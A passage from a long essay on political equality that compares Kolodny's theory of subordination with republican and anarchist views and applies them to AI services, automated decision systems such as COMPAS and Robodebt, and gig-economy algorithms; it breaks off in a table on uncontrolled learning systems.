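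Now suppose that five of the nine always vote for party B and four for party A. A's supporters draw the map, putting three B voters in one district and two A voters and one B voter in each of the others. A wins two of the three seats with a minority of the votes, but the test still gives everyone one chance in four because it doesn't account for how people actually vote.

The test also tolerates permanent minorities. In a club of five where the same three members always outvote the same two, Kolodny's measure gives each member a 37.5% chance of casting the deciding vote, although neither of the two could ever change a result. Pettit finds this standard disappointingly undemanding. Kolodny accepts both consequences and calls the assumption about voting patterns "utterly artificial and unrealistic".

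Without this assumption, though, the test would use people's real opinions, and anyone with sufficiently unpopular views would count as having less influence. Making them equal might then require giving them extra votes. Most people would not consider a voter politically inferior just because hardly anyone agrees with her. Kolodny also has other grounds for criticising a rigged map, and Wilson notes that the book explains separately what is wrong with partisan gerrymandering.

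His theory demands much more outside the polling station, where people influence one another's votes. Sharp reads it as requiring limits on inequality of wealth, because the rich can turn money into influence. Pettit notes that full equality of influence may be infeasible, or that achieving it may restrict free expression. Still, this part of the theory matters most for AI. The controller in the million-voter example would pass the formal test, so the objection would have to be that the voters' influence was no longer informed and autonomous, as equal influence requires.

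### Could Torvald solve the problem by being nice?

Pettit's main criticism is that, on Kolodny's account, the powerful can end subordination by changing their attitude. He returns to Torvald and Nora, the couple in *A Doll's House*. Pettit thinks Kolodny has to say Nora's problem is solved if Torvald is well-meaning enough, even though Torvald keeps his power over her.

Nora could also end her subordination herself by refusing to feel afraid or grateful. Pettit finds this implication troubling because it makes her partly to blame if she doesn't refuse. If the wrong is domination, she has no such duty to refuse, since defying Torvald would not remove his power.

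Pettit concludes that law is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent subordination. Good attitudes could prevent it without any law, and a new law might leave people feeling as inferior as before. In a later version of the paper, he similarly argues that officials could probably avoid being superiors just by treating Kolodny's conditions as ideals for their own conduct, even if nobody could enforce them. Kolodny encourages this reading when he writes that equal influence can rest on people's disposition to respect it.

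The point that law is insufficient seems more like a strength of Kolodny's theory than a weakness. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but many people still treated Dalits as inferiors. A theory of equal standing should imply that something was still wrong.

Whether law is necessary is a harder question. Pettit assumes that a change of attitude would also remove differences in comparative power and regard, but these depend on other people. In the play, a wife cannot borrow money without her husband's consent. Torvald may deplore this rule, but lenders will still give his word more weight than Nora's. A white hitchhiker who hates the drivers' prejudice still gets a lift because of it. Kolodny can therefore argue that one person's goodwill is often not enough, and that ending the hierarchy would take a change in the law or in how everyone else behaves. Pettit's criticism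 is strongest against power that operates only between two people.

Kolodny's 2025 reply, written before Pettit's paper, also strengthens his position on officials. The book had left open whether a state without equal influence might avoid subordinating anyone. Kolodny now admits that the book was unclear and proposes two thresholds of power. Professors and flight attendants pass the first, so they must satisfy Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion. The higher levels of the state also pass the second, so they must satisfy equal influence as well. This rules out a benevolent autocrat, though it doesn't quite settle whether officials must be *unable* to disregard the people or merely unwilling to. The power to remove and overrule officials, which Wilson describes, suggests that they must be unable to.

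### The company head who never interferes

Suppose most citizens of a country use one AI service, and only the head of the company that runs it can change its answers about politics, though she never does.

On the republican view, a person who could secretly make an AI service mislead its users about candidates or policies dominates them even if she never does so, just as a kind master still dominates his slave. The complaint would be weaker if she could only make the service openly refuse to discuss politics, because refusing to help someone is not usually interference. The company that runs the service dominates the users too. If six directors had to agree on any change, perhaps no single director would dominate anyone, but the company still would.

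On Kolodny's view, the company cannot be anyone's superior, but its head may be. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a gentle giant could overpower a whole community but does not want to, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans think he dominates the community, while on Kolodny's view he is not its superior because he does not exercise his power.

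The company head is less like the giant, who has withdrawn to a hill, than she seems, because her service has to respond somehow when people ask about immigration or taxes, even if it only declines to answer. If she approved those responses, she has already used her power, and "never changes anything" just means that she is content with the result. To be like the giant, she would have to leave the answers to other people and take no interest in them.

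Icardi prefers an account by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who distinguishes between power that comes from lucky circumstances and power that rests on social structure. On her account, a mugger who happens to catch someone alone does not dominate them unless a lasting inequality between them, such as sexism, supports his power. The company head would dominate users on this account too if her power came from her position and shares, which do not disappear when circumstances change. Kolodny replies that Gädeke's theory is really about hierarchy and so supports his own view.

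The table applies the two views to variations on the case, assuming that she did not choose the service's present answers. As Pettit reads Kolodny, the result depends heavily on who knows about her power and how they react.

| Variation | Does she dominate users? | Does she subordinate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company knows of her power | Yes | No, on Pettit's reading |
| Everyone knows, but she disowns the power and nobody defers to her | Yes | Probably not |
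| Everyone knows, and she enjoys the favours that people do her because of it | Yes | Yes |
| She has lost the power, but users still believe in it and defer to her | No | Yes |

The first row is a serious difficulty for Kolodny if Pettit reads him correctly. Hidden control over what most citizens hear about politics seems worse for political equality than open control, because nobody can organise against it. Kolodny could reply that users whose information depends on her consent lack equal opportunity for informed, autonomous influence. But he requires equal influence to prevent subordination, so he would have to explain how equal influence could be missing where there is no subordination to prevent.

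Kolodny's view better explains the wrong done to people who never use the service. Whoever controls the service cannot mislead them through it, so she doesn't dominate them directly. But they still live under a government chosen by other people's votes, and she has far more power over those votes than they do. Leaving the service therefore wouldn't free a citizen from her influence, so the option to leave does little to temper it. Republicans can make the same complaint less directly, because they require citizens to share control of the state equally.

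The two views also call for different remedies. A republican would want someone outside the company, answerable to users, to be able to block her changes. Under Kolodny's theory, a sincere promise never to interfere might be enough if other people also stopped deferring to her, but the theory also supports firmer remedies. Least Discretion requires an impersonal reason why running the service takes one person deciding its political answers alone, and it is hard to think of one. Her influence over what most citizens learn about their government is also much closer to a minister's than a professor's. If it crosses Kolodny's second threshold, replacing her with careful, impartial experts would not be enough, and citizens would need equal influence over the experts' decisions.

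## Why do anarchists hold that no centralised power can secure equality?

Anarchists doubt that citizens could ever have equal influence over the people who govern them. They agree with republicans that a kind master is still a master, and they think every state is a master, even a democratic republic with good courts. Their tradition took shape in nineteenth-century Europe, and its best-known early writers are Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a French printer, and two Russian noblemen, Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin, who were also socialists and wanted land and factories to be common property.

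### The argument in steps

None of the three set the argument out formally, but their books together support this version:

1. In any state, some people enforce the rules on everyone else, which gives them a power over others that nobody else has over them.
2. Elections change who holds this power, but whoever wins still has it.
3. People who hold it for long become a class with interests of their own, above all in staying in power.
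4. The state protects the property of the rich and the rich support the state, so a reform that leaves either in place will fail.
5. Citizens are political equals only if none has a superior standing or a superior say in how all are governed.

Therefore no state can make its citizens political equals, however it chooses its officials and however well they behave.

In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), Bakunin defends the claim about enforcers by asking the followers of Karl Marx, who wanted workers to take over the state, whether all of the nearly forty million Germans of the time could belong to the government. If they could, there would be nobody left to govern and so no state. Otherwise, some Germans would still be ruling the others.

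In *What is Property?* (1840), Proudhon denies that heredity, a vote or even universal suffrage can make it legitimate for one person to govern another. He adds that a ruler who governs only in the name of the majority is insecure, because the minority may one day become the majority and throw out all of that ruler's laws.

These two claims support the conclusion only if every lasting difference in power makes people unequal. Pettit and Kolodny both deny this. They think officials can have special powers without being anyone's master or superior if citizens have enough control over them. Anarchists therefore also need to show that citizens' control won't last. Their claims about a ruling class and about property are meant to show this.

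### A new ruling class

Bakunin predicted that workers who came to run a socialist state would stop being workers. They would look down on other workers "from the governing heights of the State" and represent only themselves. He also predicted that a central state bank would control trade, industry, farming and science, while state engineers commanded the rest of the population like an army.

Bakunin wrote this 44 years before the Russian Revolution. In *Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, Anarcho calls it truly prophetic of Soviet rule, though unfair to Marx, whom Bakunin accused of dreaming of dictatorship. But Soviet voters had only one party to choose from, so their experience doesn't show that officials in a democracy escape voters' control.

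In *God and the State* (1871), Bakunin says that even assemblies elected by universal suffrage turn within a few years into a political aristocracy, "privileged in fact though not in law". His examples are the United States and Switzerland. Swiss voters have had a check on that aristocracy since 1874, because anyone who collects enough signatures can force a national vote on a new federal law.

Marx (1926) answered Bakunin line by line in private notes, *Conspectus of Bakunin’s Statism and Anarchy*, published only after both men had died. He asks whether every member of a trade union sits on its executive committee. He also thinks Bakunin would have stopped worrying about domination if he had known anything about a manager's position in a workers' cooperative. Marx argues that once workers own everything in common, handing out jobs is a business matter that gives nobody power over anybody.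 A cooperative's manager, for example, gives orders all day, but the workers who take them can dismiss him.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels concluded that organisation itself produces oligarchy, or rule by a few. Michels, a former member of Germany's Social Democratic Party, studied socialist parties and unions because they were committed to equality. If even they had entrenched leaders, other organisations probably would too. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in one meeting, so it needs delegates and paid officials. The officials soon know more than the members about law, money and tactics, and they also run the party's newspapers. Most members stay away from meetings and are glad that someone else does the work. Officials who used to be manual workers have a lot to lose by going back to their old jobs.

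Michels's "iron law" has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties regularly voted each other out of office. Printers were well paid and proud of their trade, so a defeated officer could return to it without losing much. They also spent much of their free time together, which made it easier to organise an opposition. Entrenchment therefore looks like a strong tendency that depends partly on how much officials stand to lose, and a state could reduce it by keeping their privileges small.

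### Government by scientists

Bakunin didn't think wiser rulers would help. In *God and the State* he imagines a learned academy that makes the laws out of pure love of truth and in line with the latest discoveries. He calls this a monstrosity and gives three reasons. Science is always incomplete, so forcing people's lives to fit it would injure them wherever it was wrong. People who obeyed laws they didn't understand, because they revered science, would stop thinking for themselves. And the academy would soon care mainly about keeping its power, and would keep it by making society "ever more stupid and consequently more in need of its government".

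The second reason would apply even to an academy that was always right and could not be corrupted. Its subjects might be very well governed, but they would have no informed, autonomous influence over how they were governed. Bakunin adds that if they did understand why the laws were right, they wouldn't need the academy. That goes too far, since someone can understand why bridges need safety standards without being able to write them.

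Bakunin did not object to experts. He says he defers to the bootmaker about boots and asks an engineer about a railway, but he consults several experts, compares their advice, and remains free to ignore all of it. This works well for boots, which each person can choose separately. But a town usually has a single sewer system, so a resident who rejects the engineer's advice still has to use the sewer that was built on that advice.

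In *What is Property?*, Proudhon had proposed something close to what Bakunin attacked. A section of the Academy of Sciences would be responsible for the science of government, and its permanent secretary would be prime minister. Any citizen could send the academy a paper, and no opinion would count until somebody had proved it, so reason would govern and "nobody is king". Bakunin's objection applies here too, because somebody at the academy would have to decide what counts as proof.

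### Law and the landlord

Kropotkin, in *Law and Authority* (1886), argues that law seems to deserve respect because it mixes two kinds of rules. Some are customs that every society needs and that people followed long before anyone wrote them down. Others protect the privileges of rulers. The same legal code forbids killing and requires people to pay tithes to the priest, as if both rules had the same standing.

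Kropotkin estimates that about half of all laws protect property, and another third maintain a government that mostly serves property owners. He gives the example of a man who owns a house in Paris that other people built. Most of its value comes from the streets, shops and theatres around it, which are the work of some fifty generations, and the same house would be worth far less in Siberia. Kropotkin thinks nobody would dispute a person's right to a cottage he had built himself, whereas the owner of the Paris house needs police and judges to protect his claim. Gilens and Page's results on the influence of affluent Americans give some support to his other claim, that owners shape the law.

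Kropotkin is less convincing about laws against violence. If a country repealed them all, he claims, the number of attacks would not rise by one. Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969, and before the army arrived, people had robbed six banks and looted about a hundred shops. Kropotkin could point out that most of this was theft, which he expected to disappear along with private property, but two people were also shot dead.

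Republicans such as Pettit draw the opposite conclusion about property. He argues that without a state, "wealth and power tend to accumulate in fewer and fewer hands", and that informal customs would be too weak to protect the poor. Kinna and Prichard (2019), in *Anarchism and non-domination*, reply that this accumulation depends on a particular kind of ownership, which the state itself enforces. A landlord can own a thousand houses only if somebody will evict tenants who stop paying. Proudhon would have let people keep what they use but not charge others for using the rest, so nobody could accumulate houses to rent out.

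The reply works well for rents and company shares, but people can also accumulate armed followers and enforce their claims themselves. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no king, army or police, and whoever won a case had to carry out the judgment. Most farmers relied on a chieftain for this. There were about forty chieftaincies at first, but by the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of them. These families fought one another until the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king in the 1260s. An anarchist can answer that Iceland had private property in land, and that its chieftains could buy and sell their offices. Still, great inequalities of power evidently don't need a state to enforce them, so abolishing the police would not secure equality unless something also stopped the rich from hiring private forces.

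### Republicanism carried through

Kinna and Prichard regard anarchism as republicanism applied consistently. They argue that if freedom means not depending on a master, republicans stopped too soon when they abolished slavery and kings. Proudhon pointed out that emancipation freed slaves but left their owners the land, so the freed slaves had to become their former owners' tenants. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, also an anarchist, made the same point about wages. A former slave owner can no longer order his slave John into the cesspool, but if he has money he can choose among hundreds of men who need the work. Wilbur, in *Notes on What is Property?*, quotes Proudhon's suggestion that members of republican secret societies replace their oath of hatred to royalty with one of "hatred to property".

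Kinna and Prichard accuse Pettit of exempting the state and private property from his own test. He compares living under a state to living with gravity, and private property to the natural environment. They reply that people created both and can change them, so republicans should ask whether either makes some people masters of others. openDemocracy's *Anarchists and republicans* traces the whole disagreement to whether law can make power non-arbitrary. Republicans think the right kind of law can, while anarchists think state power is arbitrary by nature.

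The accusation is only partly fair, because Pettit exempts the fact that everyone has to live under some state, but not the way any particular state is run. The criticism is stronger on property, because legislatures often rewrite the rules of ownership, and those rules largely determine who depends on whom.

Kinna and Prichard say much less about what should replace the state. Under the plan they take from Proudhon, people would hold things by using them and negotiate their claims democratically, group by group. But when two families want the same field, somebody has to decide who gets it, and whoever decides has power over the loser. Kinna and Prichard themselves doubt that any constitution can guarantee freedom from domination. If they are right, anarchists apply a stricter test than republicans do but know of no institution that passes it.

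### Wolff's different argument

Philosophers often have another argument in mind when they discuss anarchism. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff starts from autonomy, which he takes to be a duty to decide for oneself what is right. A state claims authority, a right to be obeyed. Someone who obeys the state just because it commands him has let others decide for him, so Wolff concludes that nobody can be autonomous and also accept the state's authority. He allows that a passenger on a sinking ship may sensibly follow the captain's orders to prevent chaos, but that passenger has decided this for himself and hasn't accepted that the captain has a right to command him.

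Wolff's argument is about whether people have a duty to obey, and Kinna and Prichard complain that philosophers who argue this way mostly ignore property. The argument also has little to do with equality, so answering it would not answer Bakunin. It applies even to a club whose members have equal power and decide by majority vote, because the outvoted members still have to accept a decision they think is wrong. And someone who obeys a tyrant purely out of prudence keeps his autonomy, in Wolff's sense, but is still the tyrant's inferior.

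### Equal before the enforcer

The oldest reply to anarchists is that people can be equals only if someone rules them all. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would be roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. He argued that this equality would make everyone afraid of everyone else, and that they could become safe only by accepting a sovereign, before whom all subjects are equal as servants are before their master.

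Immanuel Kant thought that even well-meaning people would need a state, because they would disagree about their rights. Suppose two neighbours disagree about where one farm ends, and the stronger one moves the fence. He may believe the land is his, but he has still imposed his opinion on someone who has as much right to judge as he does. If a public court has power over both, neither has to submit to the other.

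This is a serious problem for anarchists, because the weaker neighbour needs help from somewhere. But Hobbes and Kant show only how subjects can be equal to one another. Both put the ruler above that equality, and Kant says the head of state may coerce everyone and be coerced by no one. Anarchists say the state's enforcers stand above everyone else in the same way. Having a single superior may still be better for equality than being surrounded by stronger neighbours, especially if the subjects can vote him out.

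Some republicans and Kantians claim that even perfectly good people would need a state to be free. The philosopher Daniel Guillery argues against this in *Domination and enforcement*. He imagines a society without a state in which nobody would ever wrong anyone else. Some people and groups would still be stronger than others, so by Pettit's definition they would dominate the weak just by being able to interfere with them.

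Guillery then adds a state. It can restrain every strong person and group, but it is now the strongest group itself. Dividing its powers makes it unlikely to *want* to persecute anyone, but nobody wanted to before either. Pettit's answer is that the people control the state by being ready to resist it. But a citizen needs others' help to resist a state, and in the society without one, they would have been just as ready to help her against a strong neighbour. So the state protects its citizens from domination no better than they could have protected each other without it. Guillery makes a similar reply to Kantians who say that a state acts on everyone's will instead of one person's. Officials can ignore that common will, and again it is other people who stop them.

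He stresses that this argument does not justify dismantling any actual state. It shows that people need states because of their failings, as James Madison suggested when he wrote that angels would need no government. The argument gives anarchists an ideal, but it also counts against their alternative, since a member of a commune would depend on her neighbours' support just as a citizen does.

*Domination, the State and Anarchism* defends a more moderate anarchist view, on which every state dominates but some do so less than others. It argues that a state must be able to keep people out, and that excluding them because of where they were born fails to treat them as agents. It also points out that many anarchists would themselves use some coercion. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta, for example, accepted that a community could exclude people who persistently broke its rules. But a village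 that can expel a member has the kind of one-sided power over him that anarchists attribute to the state.

### Hidden leaders and scattered lords

Kropotkin wanted free groups to run their own affairs and to federate for anything larger. But even a simple federation can give people very unequal influence. Suppose a million people form groups of a hundred, each group sends one delegate to a middle council of a hundred, and each middle council sends one of its members to a single top council of a hundred. If every level decides by majority, a proposal needs 51 votes at the top. Each of those 51 delegates needed the support of 51 members of a middle council, and each of those members needed the support of 51 people in their own group. So 51 × 51 × 51, or 132,651 people, could be enough to decide for the whole million.

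That is just over 13%, though only an unlikely pattern of opinion would produce a figure so low. A parliament elected by districts has a similar fault, but with only two levels the minimum is about 26%. Anarchists usually want groups to give their delegates binding instructions and to recall those who ignore them. This holds delegates to their group's decisions but doesn't raise the minimum, because each group's minority still isn't counted at the next level.

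Small groups without formal leaders have another problem, which the American feminist Jo Freeman described in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay that began as a talk in 1970. Many women's groups then refused to have officers or rules. Freeman argued that such groups get a structure anyway, usually a circle of friends who talk things over between meetings. The other members don't know how the group makes decisions, and they can't vote out someone who holds no office. When journalists wanted a spokeswoman, they picked one themselves, and the movement could not replace her because it had never chosen her. Freeman recommended that groups openly assign tasks to particular people, rotate the tasks, and share information with everyone.

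Freeman was writing from her own experience, so her essay doesn't show how common such circles were. The anarchist Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, defending small groups of friends against the impersonal organisations that many women had joined the movement to escape. Both may be right, since a circle of friends can be a pleasant way to do politics for those in it. Kinna and Prichard are closer to Freeman's view, arguing that anarchists need constitutions as well as empowered people.

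In the anarchist essay *Against Decentralism*, Ajesiroo (2023) points out that power was widely scattered in feudal Europe, where the nobles kept the king in check, yet serfs still had to hand over most of what they produced. Even a society made up only of cooperatives without bosses could be hierarchical if each looked after only its own members, because someone too ill to contribute might then have no right to food or medicine. Ajesiroo also criticises the anarchists of the Spanish Civil War, who put workers in charge of factories but tolerated rigid leaders and labour camps.

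The essay's main remedy is to educate people until they no longer tolerate any hierarchy. Equality would then depend on the attitudes of nearly everybody, and even anarchists have not always supported equality for everyone. Proudhon, who wanted nobody to be king, wrote in a footnote to *What is Property?* that he would sooner exclude women from society than emancipate them.

### The councils of Rojava

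The largest recent attempt to govern through local councils was in northern Syria, in an area many Kurds call Rojava. The plan came from Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was then fighting the Turkish government. Öcalan had given up the goal of a Kurdish state, partly under the influence of Murray Bookchin, an American who wanted federations of town assemblies. Öcalan's followers in Syria were able to start carrying out the plan in July 2012, when the Syrian army withdrew from most Kurdish towns.

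The basic unit was the commune, which usually covered a few dozen to a few hundred households. It had committees for matters such as disputes, defence and the local economy. Communes sent delegates to neighbourhood councils, which sent delegates to district councils, and so on upwards. A man and a woman shared each leading post, and women also had their own councils.

In practice one party dominated, the Democratic Union Party (PYD), which was the PKK's Syrian sister party and controlled the main militia and the police. Human Rights Watch's *Under Kurdish Rule* (2014) documented arbitrary arrests of the party's opponents. In 2017 the authorities closed offices of rival Kurdish parties. Later that year they held elections for communes and local councils, which the main rival bloc boycotted, but the planned vote for a regional parliament never took place. The International Crisis Group reported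 that organisers trained by the PKK often had more power than the officials they supposedly advised. These organisers resembled the hidden leaders Freeman described, but they also had an army.

The administration had courts, prisons and, from 2014, conscription, so it was close to being a state. Its clearest success for equality was a rule that put women in half of the leading posts, in a region where they had held very few. The rule came from the movement's leaders, and many local councils might never have adopted it on their own.

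Rojava ended in military defeat. Turkey and its Syrian allies seized the district of Afrin in 2018 and a strip along the border in 2019. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government in Damascus wanted the region back. Its forces took most of the territory in January 2026, helped by Arab fighters who deserted the Kurdish-led army. On 30 January that army's commanders agreed to merge their troops and the civil administration into the Syrian state.

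Rojava was at war for nearly its whole existence, so it is hard to know how its councils would have worked in peace. The PYD may have kept control because enemies surrounded it, or it may have done so even in peace, as Michels would have predicted. Hobbes's reply is stronger between societies than within one. A federation of councils has to survive next to states that have central armies, and Rojava lasted more than thirteen years only by building an army that its councils never really controlled.

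## Do the republican and anarchist arguments apply to control by algorithms?

Republicans and anarchists both wrote about people who rule other people. A program that turns down a visa application isn't a person and has no wish to be anyone's master. If such programs left officials with less to decide, they might even bring citizens closer to equality than elections or communes have.

### Officials without moods

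Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make the best case for this view. They start from a weakness in the republican ideal of a government of laws, which is that the people who apply laws usually have some discretion. American police, for example, may stop and frisk a person on "reasonable suspicion". If citizens had equal influence over this standard, accepted the reasons for it and could complain about any search, Pettit would call an unwelcome search "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram answer that the standard is vague and the authorities usually defer to the officer, so the person being searched still depends on the officer's will.

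A program could apply the rule instead. Sparks and Jayaram argue that it could not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because only agents can dominate and a program has no will or intentions. It would also treat the same facts the same way every time, so people could learn the rules and plan around them without having to win its favor. A badly designed program might misinterpret a law, but it would never do so in bad faith.

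They draw a similar conclusion from Kolodny's view that only other human beings can be a person's superiors. Kolodny has written favourably about inherited laws, since the dead who made them cannot outrank the living. Unlike the dead, a program could enforce laws, but on his view it would not outrank anybody either.

Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that a program may simply carry out its makers' wishes, as when a bank automates its lending. Customers don't choose the bankers and can't contest the decisions, and the criteria serve the bank. An automated system reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce it, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it gives weight only to factors that everyone could accept. But an appeal to a human official brings back the discretion that the program removed. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that another program could hear some appeals, though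 somebody would then have to decide whether that program works.

Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease about whom people can blame when an algorithm decides. A defendant can resent the judge who sentences him, and the judge may feel that resentment. Nobody can usefully resent a program, and its designer can often say, sometimes truthfully, that she could not have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being able to blame those in power may be part of being their equal, since the lower castes in a caste system are not allowed to criticise their rulers at all. They are not sure how much this matters, and many people would give up the chance to resent a judge in return for a fairer sentence.

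### Where the discretion goes

Automation moves discretion from individual officials to whoever decides what the program does. Suppose 1,000 officials each handle 1,000 cases a year, and the law leaves them free to decide one case in ten. Each official has discretion over 100 people. If one program replaces them all, the same 100,000 people depend on whoever wrote its rules. A claimant who met a hostile official might have found a kinder one at another office, but the program applies the same rules at every office, even if they are harsh.

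This change isn't always for the worse, because one published rule is much easier to watch than a thousand officials, and a court can strike it down for everybody at once. But republicans now have to ask what checks there are on the designers and their employers. As *A More Equal Future?* argues in discussing the promise of unbiased decisions, the effects of machine learning depend on design choices that favour some social groups' interests over others', and consistency doesn't remove those choices.

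Explaining the rules would not be enough either. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, considers systems used by courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices, because people need these institutions to exercise their basic liberties. She imagines a dictator who explains exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They know more than most dictators' subjects, but they still can't stop him. Maas thinks inviting citizens to help design AI systems has the same limitation unless the law lets citizens force developers to listen.

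Workers for delivery and taxi apps are already subject to something like Maas's dictator, except that it doesn't explain its decisions. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, draw on studies of Uber and Deliveroo, in which software assigned jobs, changed pay from minute to minute and sometimes shut workers' accounts without warning. In one study, Uber drivers had to accept a trip before they knew where the passenger was going. Sathuluri (2026) describes an investigation in which Human Rights Watch accused seven American platforms, including Uber and DoorDash, of using such systems to dismiss workers instantly and without due process.

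Muldoon and Raekstad argue that people still dominate these workers when software gives the orders. They think the morally important decisions are those of the company's owners and managers, who choose the system and keep it running. They also describe courier cooperatives that use their own dispatch software. The software still matches riders to orders and works out routes, but the riders own the business and can change the software. This comparison is a good reason to think the domination comes from whoever controls the software rather than from the software itself.

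Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, extends the republican complaint to advertising and social media. He opens with a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise, and compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The example is weak, because people also hide presents from flatmates who don't dominate them. Hamilton is more convincing about companies' power over politics. In 2024, a man in Wyoming ran for mayor with a chatbot that he promised would make the decisions, and OpenAI cut off his access. He stayed on the ballot and lost heavily. OpenAI may have been right, but no voter or election official had any part in its decision. Because these companies don't meet Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, Hamilton regards his argument as complementary to theirs.

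In an article also called *Digital Domination*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac (2022) calls this kind of power "quasi-public" domination, because a private company dominates people in their role as citizens. A platform that can suspend a campaign group's account controls one of the means by which people hold governments to account, whereas a husband or an employer usually controls other parts of a person's life. Defenders of the platforms reply that these companies gave ordinary people a voice in the first place. Aytac answers that those who give people new options can still dominate them later, as a lender may dominate a borrower.

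Suspending an account removes an option, so it clearly counts as interference in Pettit's sense. Ranking is harder to classify. Aytac argues that a feed which rewards angry posts makes reasoned debate harder, and so penalises people who prefer it, but he accepts that the evidence on polarisation is mixed. He makes a better argument in a later paper, *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, where he points out that a feed could show opinions in proportion to how many people already hold them, or give unpopular opinions extra room so that they have a chance to gain support. Both designs can be defended as treating citizens equally. The company decides which kind of equality everyone gets, and this gives it a superior say in how people are governed even if it interferes with nobody.

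### One company's idea of fairness

Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind it, then called Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both claims were largely correct.

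To see how this can happen, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each (the numbers are invented). In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
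| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, then the share of harmless people flagged is *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*. If *p* differs between groups while *t* and *v* do not, the share of harmless people flagged has to differ too, unless the program never flags a harmless person or never catches a reoffender. Better engineering can shrink the gap, but unless prediction is perfect, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

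Northpointe made the choice, and as Lazar notes, a choice like that affects thousands of cases. The republican argument applies only partly, because the company is an agent but the power to imprison belongs to a judge, who may ignore the score. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year sentence in Wisconsin because the company kept its formula secret, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. The court required that judges see a written warning about the program's limits and that they not let the score determine the sentence. It did not make the company reveal how it weighs the factors.

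Still, a county can stop using COMPAS, and a legislature could decide by law which errors matter most. The company's power therefore lasts only as long as public bodies leave the choice to it. Human judges also have to trade one kind of error against another, usually without saying so, and hardly anyone could have tested a single judge as thoroughly as ProPublica tested COMPAS. On this point Sparks and Jayaram are right that automation can help, provided outsiders can obtain the results.

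### Division by twenty-six

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Those benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only the total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Take a student who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights in which she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the program concludes that she received A$400 too much each time, and sends her a debt of A$5,200. She actually owes nothing. (The benefit rule here is simplified.)

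Officials had used averages before, but they had also checked with employers. The new scheme left recipients to prove the average wrong, often with payslips several years old. The department went from about 20,000 such reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In approving a settlement in 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". By its figures, Robodebt cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

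People had a formal right to contest their debts, first through a departmental review and then at a tribunal. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Such rulings were private and not binding in other cases, and the government didn't appeal against them, so the scheme continued. The commission found that government lawyers had warned about averaging as early as 2014. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled her debt and argued that there was nothing left to decide. A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, made the government concede in November 2019 that such debts were unlawful. By then it had taken her tax refund. Under pressure from a class action, the government refunded others, and in 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

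Robodebt used simple arithmetic that almost anyone could check, with no machine learning. The government's power came from being able to accuse hundreds of thousands of people cheaply, while each of them had to answer alone. The common worry that people cannot challenge AI because nobody understands it therefore covers only part of the problem. A machine-learning system could give a government the same power and also be hard to understand.

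The scheme had several of the virtues that Sparks and Jayaram describe, since it was free of moods and favouritism and an elected government had introduced it. They can fairly reply that it failed their other conditions, because few people would accept a false income as a reason for a debt and appeals changed so little. But Robodebt suggests that they undervalue discretion. An official who looked at the student's file might have noticed that she had lost her job halfway through the year. Officials who can use their judgement may misuse it against the public, but they can also protect the public from a bad order, as officials in Berlin did when they refused to obey Kapp.

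### When nobody is in control

Robodebt and COMPAS both had a controller who could change them at will. The republican and anarchist arguments are harder to apply when a system learns its own behaviour and nobody effectively controls it, or when many systems together produce an effect that nobody chose. The table shows which premises hold.

| Premise | Tool that its controller can change | Learning system that nobody effectively controls | Many systems with a joint effect that nobody chose |
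|---|---|---|---|
| *Republican:* an agent holds the power | Yes, the controller | Perhaps the system itself | No |
| It can interfere with people | Yes | Yes | Each system can, but the joint effect has no author |
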